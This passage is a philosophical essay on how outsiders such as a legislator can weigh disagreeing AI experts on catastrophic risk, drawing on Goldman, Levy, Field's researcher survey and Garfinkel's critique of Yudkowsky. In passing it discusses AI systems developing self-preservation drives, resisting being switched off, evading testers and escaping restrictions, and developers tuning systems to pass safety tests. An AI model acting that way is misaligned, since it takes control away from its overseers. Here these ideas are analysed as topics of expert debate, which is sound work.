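The best-known case in AI concerns Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could endanger humanity, and many people who had ignored such warnings from others took notice. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum essay, describes a friend of its author who changed his mind because of Hinton, and discusses whether he should have.

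The essay credits the pioneers with 30 to 40 years' experience each, and with backing neural networks when most AI researchers preferred programs that manipulate symbols. It then lists three reasons to give them less credit. By 2023 other people were building the most advanced models. The pioneers had also been drawn to neural networks by their resemblance to the brain, but according to the essay the networks probably succeed because they can form rich representations. And like almost everyone, the pioneers had not foreseen how fast AI would advance in the preceding few years.

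One commenter objected that the brain may owe its own abilities to the same kind of representations, in which case imitating it was sensible. The author answered that the pioneers had not worked out from first principles why their method would improve with more data and computing power, but admitted that this was a high bar. The commenter has a point, because choosing the right thing to copy is a skill, even for someone who cannot explain why it works. But it is a skill at choosing research directions, and forecasting how extremely capable systems will behave requires other skills as well.

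The pioneers' disagreement is a bigger problem for the friend. LeCun has had much the same career as Hinton but is unconvinced that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They both know deep learning, so that knowledge cannot explain why they disagree. If the friend defers to Hinton for being a pioneer, he has the same reason to defer to LeCun.

Ballantyne's account suggests breaking the forecast into parts. The research of all three pioneers is fairly close to the question of whether training could give a system goals that its designers did not intend, but much further from whether companies would notice in time and whether governments could make them stop. A pioneer who gives one overall probability of disaster, even if it is practically zero, is combining judgments on all three questions.

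An alignment theorist who has never trained a neural network can also trespass on machine learning. He may say that the details of neural networks do not matter because his argument applies to every sufficiently capable agent. This is a version of the reply that the other field has nothing to offer, and judging whether it is true takes some knowledge of neural networks. He would be safer claiming only that if training produces a system that pursues a long-term goal, the system will tend to resist being switched off. Ballantyne treats such conditional claims as within the speaker's own field. The legislator can then ask a machine-learning researcher how likely the condition is.

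A machine-learning engineer who dismisses alignment theory as empty speculation is claiming that another field has nothing to offer. Ballantyne thinks people can justifiably dismiss astrology this way. The forum post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this argument convinces only those who already think the field is worthless, and that people could use it just as well against religion or critical theory. The engineer needs evidence an outsider can assess, such as a list of the theorists' failed predictions.

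### How much AI researchers know about alignment

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe), tried to measure how well AI researchers know the ideas behind warnings about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66% of respondents described themselves as academic researchers, 16% as working in industry and 9% as safety researchers.

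Field asked respondents how familiar they were with four terms from alignment research and four from machine learning. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The table lists the terms from least to most familiar, with the percentage of respondents who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

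| Term | Area of research | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Alignment | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | Alignment | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment | 63% | 58% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 44% | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | Alignment | 30% | 33% |
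| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 0% | 2% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

The abstract of Field's paper states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which does not fit the 63% in the table. The 21% are those who said they knew it well or a fair amount. About 16% more knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, plus some of the 63%. People can also have an idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control. More than 40% barely knew two of the machine-learning terms, so unfamiliar vocabulary is not unique to alignment research.

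Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
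| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
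| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it will have no goals of its own, that someone can always switch it off, and that others exaggerate the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the alignment terms. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive to preserve itself, worried more about catastrophe, and were more likely to work in safety. These are only tendencies. At least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though they may have had other catastrophes in mind, such as those from people misusing AI.

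Respondents who knew the alignment terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing alignment research than from rejecting its premises. He quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that AI researchers usually specialise in one branch, and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity.

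The relationship is weaker than Field's summary suggests. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The direction of causation is also unclear. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read alignment research, and people who find the first few pages implausible have a reason to stop. People who know astrological terms are presumably more likely to believe in astrology, but that is not evidence that astrology is true. People who know a lot about viruses may also worry more about pandemics, with better reason. The legislator cannot tell from the correlation alone which of these cases alignment research resembles.

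The figures for safety researchers are especially uncertain. If 9% of all 111 respondents worked in safety, that is about ten people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the project. Even fewer may have rated the statements, since all nine of their average ratings are consistent with a group of seven. They knew the machine-learning terms slightly less well than the other respondents, which is some evidence that alignment specialists risk trespassing too. But a handful of people, mostly from one programme, cannot show how common this is. About 90% of those Field contacted did not respond, and he acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

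Field also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They found Russell's piece the most convincing.

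Field takes the small changes as a sign that both camps hold robust worldviews. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of whether real familiarity with the research would change people's minds.

### When intuition deserves trust

Experts often reach a judgment without being able to give all their reasons. A witness may tell a legislator that he has worked in the field for twenty years and the design just looks wrong to him. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied its successes among firefighters and others. They expected to disagree when they began writing about such judgments together, but their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that skilled intuition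 develops only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and people have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and prompt, clear feedback.

Some nurses in newborn intensive care met both conditions. They could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Investors who pick individual shares do not meet them, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Kahneman and Klein found that people can be just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one, so a person's confidence does not help show which kind they have.

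Work on current AI models partly meets the conditions. An engineer may predict that a change in the training data will make a model refuse more harmless requests. She can find out within days whether she was right, and over the years she can make hundreds of such predictions. Her hunches about similar models deserve some trust, but less when developers switch to a new kind of model.

Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. Developers can make a similar mistake if they adjust a system until it passes a safety test and then treat the pass as confirmation that their approach works.

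Judgments about far more capable systems meet neither condition. Nobody has worked with such a system, so nobody has learned which cues to look for or received feedback on their judgments. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated specialists forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also describe financial and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but very little on their long-term ones, and become overconfident about the long term. An engineer who is usually right about next week's experiment could easily become overconfident about the next decade in the same way.

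These conditions apply only to intuition. The physicists who argued from cosmic rays had no past collider disaster to learn from, but other people could check each step of their argument and found several mistakes. An AI specialist can also give an explicit argument about systems that do not exist yet. That argument has to persuade people on its merits, and the specialist's certainty adds nothing to it.

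### Whether present experiments carry over

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* concludes that there are no real experts on the future course of AI, at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do or to climatologists today. It still advises giving the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but giving any single expert less weight than on most other questions.

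Field is more optimistic about what people can already know. He thinks that AI safety has a substantial body of well-supported theoretical and experimental results, which many AI researchers have not read. He also quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach to the subject with a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems, including minor ones that are likely to get worse. The philosophical approach considers the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. If the engineering approach is right, people who study the failures of current systems are already gaining some expertise in the failures of future ones.

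How much experiments on current models reveal about dangerous future systems depends on whether those systems will resemble current ones. The researchers in Field's survey disagree on this. The safety researchers, who were the most worried, leaned towards thinking that existing methods can produce AGI, with an average rating of 3.57, while the academics leaned against it, at 2.40. If the academics are right, experiments on current models reveal less about AGI, and the good behaviour of those models is a weak reason for reassurance.

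Even if the methods stay the same, a trend may not continue. One of Field's respondents objected to a reading that extrapolated from past progress. He pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking as they have, they would eventually be smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom. He was attacking an alarming forecast, but anyone who projects that accident rates will keep falling faces the same difficulty.

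Researchers could test how far their findings carry over to new models by recording predictions about each generation before its release. Someone whose predictions held for four generations would deserve some trust about the fifth. But if the fifth were the first that could evade its testers, that record would include no system with this ability.

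## How an outsider can tell which experts to trust

The legislator cannot wait several generations of models to see whose predictions hold. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her choose between the two groups of witnesses in front of her: how well each side argues, whether other experts agree with it, how people who assess experts rate it, what interests and biases its members have, and how often they have been right before. Counting the experts who agree can mislead her, because experts copy one another.

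### Performance in argument

According to Goldman, an argument can justify a listener's belief directly or indirectly. The justification is direct if she has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. If she cannot judge the premises, the argument can still justify her belief indirectly when she infers from the way a speaker argues that he knows more than his opponent and is therefore more likely to be right.

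Direct justification is hard to get because many of the premises are esoteric, so only a specialist can check them. An outsider can check the exoteric premises, but that may not be enough for her to judge the argument. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the worry about misaligned AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson on how AI would progress. According to Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build a system that could then improve itself very fast. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel answers that even if a fairly short program could in principle match a human mind, the main obstacle to building one might still be computing power and not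 insight. An outsider can look up the size of the genome, but she would still not know which of them draws the better inference from it.

Indirect justification requires less of the legislator. Suppose the designers reply to every problem the critics raise with the hospital system, but the critics never say what is wrong with an experiment the designers describe in support of their training method. The legislator cannot tell whether the replies are correct or the experiment is any good, but she can see that one side keeps leaving points unanswered. Goldman thinks she may reasonably treat this as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the other side knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a coached witness can give them without knowing much. Demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as in courtrooms.

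Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. This seems too strong as a general rule, but people who don't mind being wrong do have an advantage. Someone who argues that the Earth is flat can prepare answers to the few standard proofs that it is round, while his opponent can't prepare for every bad argument he might invent and may need far longer to find the mistake in one than he took to make it up.

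The legislator could reduce this advantage by asking for written answers and giving each side a month to reply. Speed and charm would then matter less. She would still have to decide whether each answer addressed the objection.

### Apparent open-mindedness

An outsider might look for signs of good intellectual character. It seems sensible to trust experts who consider opposing views, admit past mistakes and think for themselves, and she doesn't need to know computer science to notice whether they appear to do these things.

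People who lack expertise can appear open-minded, sometimes more convincingly than experts. Promoters of conspiracy theories tell their audiences to do their own research, and creationists challenge biologists to public debates. The biologists often refuse and tell people to trust the scientific consensus. To someone who knows nothing about the subject, the creationist looks open-minded and the biologist looks arrogant.

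The biologist may have good reasons for behaving like this. Science depends on a division of labour, and a researcher who checked every result herself or gave every discarded theory a fresh hearing would have little time for promising work. If experts tried to win trust by imitating their rivals' displays, they would either be insincere or do worse research. The audience judges them by its own idea of open-mindedness, though some philosophers would say, perhaps rightly, that real open-mindedness never required hearing out every theory.

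An outsider learns little about whom to trust when a critic challenges the head of an AI company to a debate, when the head declines, or when a designer says he worries about AI every day. The designer would give a legislator more useful information by naming a test result that would make him withdraw his claim about the design, because she could later find out whether that result occurred and how he responded.

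### Credentials and ratings

Degrees, professional posts and prizes record other people's judgments of an expert. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since the people who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered the methods they consider basic and accepts the facts they consider established. This is useful information if the field as a whole is sound, but a degree in an unsound field shows that the candidate shares its mistakes. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of many credentialed mental health professionals was very doubtful.

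The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed in 2011 that laypeople rank experts by markers of expertise. As Levy describes her scheme, a doctorate outranks a master's degree, an active researcher outranks someone who only has a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards rank higher still. Anderson thought anybody could find most of this information with a simple web search. Levy replies that in persistent disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Groups outside the mainstream can also found their own institutes and award their own prizes.

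The ranking gives the legislator a reason to listen less to a witness who has no training in any of the relevant fields and no published work. But it would have misled her about Yudkowsky, who lacks traditional credentials. Garfinkel thinks people should defer to Yudkowsky less than they do, but he also thinks some dismiss Yudkowsky too readily for lacking those credentials.

Credentials are more useful to an outsider when she matches them to the five kinds of expertise needed to judge the claim about the hospital system. She can ask each witness which of the claim's premises his training covers and who checked the rest.

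She could also ask specialists to rate the witnesses. The specialists would probably be better at it than she is, but she would have to choose them first. Levy points out that when people dispute which experts to trust, they seldom agree on who should rate the experts.

### Interests

The legislator can find out about the experts' interests more easily than about most things. The designers work for the company that wants the permit, which pays them partly in shares. Some of the critics work for a safety group whose donors give because they fear AI and might stop if the group concluded that the danger was small. One witness on each side has publicly defended a prediction for ten years and would be embarrassed to change his mind. Evaluators may also have interests, particularly if the developer pays them.

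A conflict of interest can lead someone to lie, but more often it affects what they sincerely believe or which results they think worth reporting. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may only pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Readers still have reason to give a favourable company study less weight than a favourable independent one.

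An outsider can give testimony less weight without treating it as false. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 60% chance that hospital staff will be able to override the system. A witness with nothing at stake would affirm this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so his word should raise her estimate to about 82%. A designer with shares in the company might affirm it 99% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false, so his word should raise her estimate only to 65%. His word should not lower her estimate, because he is still slightly more likely to affirm the claim if it is true.

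She should give a lot of weight to an admission by the same designer that staff could not override the system. On these numbers, it would lower her probability to 7%, whereas the same statement from the disinterested witness would lower it only to 18%. Similarly, when a critic whose donors fear AI concedes that a safeguard works, his concession deserves more weight than the designers' praise of it.

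These numbers are invented, and Levy doubts that a novice could supply real ones. Climate sceptics have received money from industry, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Levy accepts the common answer that any scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous, but he thinks it is insufficient. The evidence would take years to collect and require help from many laboratories, and the pressures that the sceptics complain of would make that help hard to get. Levy thinks someone who really did not know whom to trust would struggle to compare the two sides' biases, though he does not believe they are equally biased.

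Funding can also mislead people even when every study is accurate, because the studies together can give a false impression. In one of Levy's examples, the tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. An AI company could likewise pay for careful studies of harms that its systems seldom cause, and a safety group could pay only for experiments designed to make systems misbehave.

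Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than a personal financial interest, because outsiders have more trouble seeing it. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may get used to exaggerating the strength of their evidence. If the legislator asks those researchers' colleagues for a second opinion, she will be asking people with the same habit. She would do better to ask somebody in a neighbouring field who has to use the results, although neighbouring fields sometimes have rivalries of their own.

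### How a claim becomes checkable

Goldman says that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, but it is not obvious how she could use them. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that she seems to need an independent way of knowing the right answers to find out who has usually been right, and that if she had one, she would have little need of experts.

Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether the prediction was true, but on that day anyone standing in a street in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is. If an astronomer's predictions repeatedly come true, onlookers can infer that she knows something they do not, even if they never learn how she makes them.

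An expert's success is unlikely to be luck when the question had many possible answers. The engineers who landed a spacecraft on the Moon, for example, had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many possible ones. Once a novice has identified a few experts by such successes, she can also trust the people they have trained and the colleagues they recommend.

Luck is a better explanation for correct forecasts when the questions are yes-or-no. If 1,000 people each answered eight such questions about AI by tossing a coin, about four would get all eight right. Journalists would interview those four, and the legislator might never hear of the other 996. Before being impressed by a perfect record, she should ask how many people made forecasts and how hard the questions were.

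Some successes are also easier to see than others. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who fits new brake pads. The driver can tell that they work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a developer might add a safeguard and then run a system for a year without an accident, but this does not show that the safeguard prevented one. Nor does it support the critics who said the system was dangerous, though it does not clearly refute them unless they had predicted an accident within the year.

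People may disagree about what happened even after the event. Levy notes that researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected death rates, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. If a hospital ran out of a drug after staff had ignored the AI system's warning, the designers would probably blame the staff, and the critics would blame a design that relied on tired people reading warnings. The two sides could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand what would count as a failure.

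### Yudkowsky's record

The best-known attempt to apply this test in the AI dispute is Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for him. He argued that they should defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more than to those of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He supported this with five examples of what he considered overconfidence:

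| Date | Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI surpassing humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would suddenly transform the world | Very likely wrong |
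| Early 2010s | The existing arguments justified a roughly 50% chance of catastrophe | The arguments had important gaps |
| 2016 | A theorem about rational choice gives strong support to the case for AI risk | The theorem implies little or nothing about how AI will behave |

The theorem in the last row, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a single quantity. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2003 work, but mainly because it underestimated how hard and how important alignment was.

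Garfinkel called the examples on his list cherry-picked and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He had not properly read some of the works he discussed, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He also did not claim that his own record was better.

Only the first two rows are track record in Goldman's sense, because anybody can now see that nanotechnology did not wipe out humanity by 2010 and that Yudkowsky's team did not build a superhuman AI by 2020. The other rows depend on Garfinkel's judgment of technical arguments, so a novice who accepts them is deferring to him. The two clear failures are also old, since Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first prediction and not much older when he made the second. Garfinkel replies that people's style of thinking at 20 predicts something about their later style. This is plausible,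 but nobody knows how much it predicts.

The 2008 debate shows how much a prediction's grade can depend on interpretation. In his main text, Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output might plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. But in a footnote he quotes Yudkowsky as saying that such growth in a week "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, after an AI had nanotechnology, and that reaching the critical point would first take some years. Garfinkel rightly considers the prediction extreme on either reading, but a novice would still have to choose which version to grade.

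### Whether a few bad misses matter

The longest dispute in the comments was about what a record like this is evidence of. One critic objected that people who open up a new subject will make mistakes, and that many others have clean records only because they never made a large claim. He thought Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and pointed out that the effective altruism community, on whose forum the post appeared, had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and still giving Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight.

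The community's change of view is weaker evidence than the critic suggests, since a persuasive writer can win over a community whether he is right or wrong. The critic's point about silence is better. Someone who has made no predictions has no failures or successes, so the legislator should not treat that as a good record.

Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. Another commenter gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000, so donors who care about that future have little reason to fund pandemic prevention. If the chance is 50%, the same work keeps half its value.

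The critic answered with his own calculation. Suppose he gives the main claims behind Yudkowsky's research a 10% probability and Yudkowsky gives them 90%. If he halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then weights it at 30% and his own at 70%, he gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205. That is about twice his original figure, and he thought a factor of two seldom decides whether a research grant is worthwhile. He also objected to taking one number from Yudkowsky without the beliefs that go with it. A donor who moved all her money from pandemics to AI because of Yudkowsky's 99.99% figure would be ignoring his view that money can do little about AI.

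How much an expert's track record matters depends on what the listener has to decide. A researcher looking for ideas can learn a lot from someone who is often wrong but occasionally original. A legislator deciding whether a risk is too high to permit needs witnesses whose probability estimates are reliable. If a witness has a record of overconfidence, she has reason to think his argument is less likely to be sound, but she should still have someone examine it.

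An outsider should also compare experts' records. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side of the 2008 debate fits later progress better, because Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which Garfinkel regards as a dead end. The deep learning pioneers also didn't foresee how fast AI would advance. If she dismissed every expert who had been badly wrong about AI, she might have no one left to consult.

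### From forecasting to judging a design

Suppose one witness correctly predicted, year after year, which examinations AI systems would pass. This record does not show that he can tell whether a given design is safe, because he may have made his predictions by extending a line on a graph. To judge the hospital system, he would have to know what it will do when supplies run short and nobody is watching, which he cannot learn from that graph.

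An expert's record of predicting what AI systems can do may help a legislator judge one premise of a safety argument. The designers might argue that their system is safe because it could not get around its restrictions, which is a claim about its capabilities. If they have repeatedly underestimated what new systems could do, she has a good reason to doubt that claim. If they have usually been right, she can be more confident in it, but she has learned little about the rest of their argument. A critic who has repeatedly overestimated new systems deserves the same doubt when he claims that this one could escape.

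Bad habits may carry over from one subject to another more easily than knowledge does. A person can be overconfident about anything, whereas knowing how quickly AI systems improve at mathematics is useful mainly for predicting how quickly they will improve at mathematics. Garfinkel's nanotechnology example relies on this difference. Garfinkel is concerned that Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that nanotechnology, and later AI, would soon bring disaster, not that being wrong about nanotechnology makes Yudkowsky ignorant of AI.

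An outsider would learn most from an expert's record of predicting how particular designs fail, including which safeguards would break in testing, how often, and under what kind of attack. An expert who was regularly right about this has shown at least part of the skill needed to judge whether a proposed design is safe.

### Why a bigger budget may not help

Offering a large fee would not help the legislator's committee identify the best adviser. During a smallpox outbreak in Dorset in 1774, an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and two sons with cowpox, a mild cattle disease that dairy workers believed gave protection. They never caught smallpox. In May of the same year, Louis XV of France died of it, although he could afford any doctor in Europe. If the king had offered a fortune for a way to prevent smallpox, faith healers and sellers of useless remedies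 would have come forward too, and he had no way to tell that the farmer was the one to trust.

Offering more money can make the choice harder. Suppose ten people in the world could really assess the hospital system, and a modest fee attracts all of them along with 90 others who cannot. If the committee can't tell them apart, it has a 10% chance of choosing well. If it raises the fee and attracts 990 who cannot, the chance falls to 1%. Many of the unqualified candidates will sincerely believe they are experts, so a test for dishonesty would not remove them.

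One suggestion is to look for people who often correct popular misconceptions, since a fraud is more likely to tell the public what it already believes. But many frauds claim to reveal what the authorities are hiding, and someone who sincerely but wrongly believes he is an expert will also correct misconceptions and replace them with his own. Another suggestion is to see which side has left an important argument unanswered. This is Goldman's indirect justification again, and it works better for exposing obvious charlatans than for choosing between two groups of well-prepared specialists.

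Tests of ability are more promising. A colour-blind man can test whether his friend sees a difference between a red ball and a green one that look identical to him. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. His friend then says whether the man swapped them. Someone guessing would be right ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. If his friend does it, the man has good reason to believe that his friend can tell the balls apart, even though he can't do so himself.

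The committee could test a security specialist in a similar way. A second team would hide a flaw in one of two copies of a program, and the specialist would try to find the faulty copy. The committee would repeat this with new programs until luck could not plausibly explain his results. If it tested several candidates who could not talk to one another, it would also learn whether they found the same flaws.

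Such a test measures only the ability the committee thought to test. Someone who can open any lock in a minute has real expertise, but a building's weak point may be its windows. For AI, the committee may not know which abilities matter. Even if it found the best person in the world at detecting planted flaws, it could still miss a danger of a kind that nobody had thought to include in the test.

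### Whether outsiders can only extend the trust they have

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are good signs of reliability. He denies that they can rescue a novice who does not already know whom to trust. His argument has four steps:

1. Each criterion is a good guide only if the person using it applies it correctly.
2. In a dispute that persists, this takes specialist judgment. She would have to know, for example, whether a polished reply really meets an objection, or whether one side's funding distorts its results more than the other's.
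3. A novice lacks the expertise to make such judgments reliably.
4. If she settles the dispute by applying the criteria anyway, she is doing much the same as an epistemic trespasser. Once she realises this, she has a reason to distrust her own verdict.

According to Levy, people use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts its graduates, and someone who trusts a newspaper trusts the experts it interviews. Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers both see experts introduced with a title and an institution, and both reasonably take these as signs of competence. If one of them ends up with false beliefs about the climate, it is usually because they first trusted the wrong source, and checking more credentials would not help. Levy therefore wants societies to make the signs of expertise more reliable, much as traders in growing cities set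 up associations and exchanges when they could no longer rely on knowing one another.

Anderson is more hopeful. As Levy reports her view, citizens can judge who is reliable even though they cannot judge the science, and the main obstacle is that political division discourages them from using this ability. Worsnip notes that Anderson later, in 2014, called it "easy" for laypeople to identify trustworthy experts on matters such as climate change. He objects that her criteria mostly measure status, and status will not persuade anyone who thinks that scientific institutions are biased.

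On climate change, most people would trust the same experts under either account. Someone following Anderson's ranking would defer to the scientific academies and leading researchers, who agree with one another. Someone who already trusts those institutions would also defer to them under Levy's account. Anderson and Levy's disagreement matters mainly for people who distrust the institutions.

AI is a harder case for both Anderson and Levy. The legislator trusts universities and scientific prizes, but Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the risk of catastrophe, would place about equally in Anderson's ranking. If she extends her trust as Levy describes, she will trust both men. She could break the tie by asking which institutions she trusts most, but a member of her committee who admires successful companies might then side with the designers, while one who admires campaigning charities might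 side with the critics.

Levy's second step is the most doubtful when applied to a new field. He argues that people will already have settled any dispute that an easily understood track record could settle, so such records don't help with the disputes that remain. This is plausible for evolution, which people have argued about for more than 150 years, but less so for AI, where new systems appear every few months and more old predictions can be checked as their dates pass. The legislator may be among the first to check whether a witness was right about last year's models. Levy himself says he has little hope of understanding how a large language model works but can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working or producing nonsense.

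He also seems to demand too much precision. An outsider needs expertise to work out exactly how much owning shares distorts a designer's judgment, but she needs very little to see that the designer has a reason to be optimistic and that his admission of a fault is stronger evidence than his praise. Goldman himself describes the outlook for novices as mixed.

As a compromise, Worsnip suggests that an outsider could treat someone as an expert if the public recognises him as one and she has no strong reason to think him unreliable. Under this rule, she could exclude a witness who had concealed his shares in the company, or one who had wrongly predicted the date of a catastrophe three times, but not one whose side had merely lost a debate. If that left a well-qualified designer and a well-qualified critic, both with respectable records on current systems but with opposite views about the new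 one, she could not use Goldman's four tests to decide which to believe.

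## How much weight expert opinion deserves against one's own

Twelve more specialists write to the legislator's committee in support of the designers, and three in support of the critics. Counting the letters would break the tie between the two sides. Agreement among experts is the only item on Goldman's list that she has not yet tried, but its value depends on how the experts came to agree.

### When a second expert adds something

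Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that hospital staff will be able to override the system, and an expert then says they will. If the expert would say so 60% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the statement is twice as likely if true as if false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The reviewer multiplies her prior odds of 1:1 by 2 to get 2:1, a credence of 67%.

Then a second expert, Y, affirms H as well. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is a product of two factors:

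[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)]

The first factor is the 2 she has already used. The second is the probability that Y agrees with X when X is right, divided by the probability that he agrees when X is wrong. Y therefore adds evidence for H only if he is more likely to agree with X when H is true. If he repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and he adds nothing. He also adds nothing if he agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector of X.

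| Second expert | Second factor | Odds on H | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats X | 1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Agrees with X 90% of the time if H is true, 75% if it is false | 1.2 | 2.4:1 | 71% |
| As reliable as X and conditionally independent of him | 2 | 4:1 | 80% |

Two experts are conditionally independent if nothing but the truth explains their agreement. Their opinions may still be highly correlated. For example, two good astronomers will predict the same eclipse, so either prediction is an excellent guide to the other.

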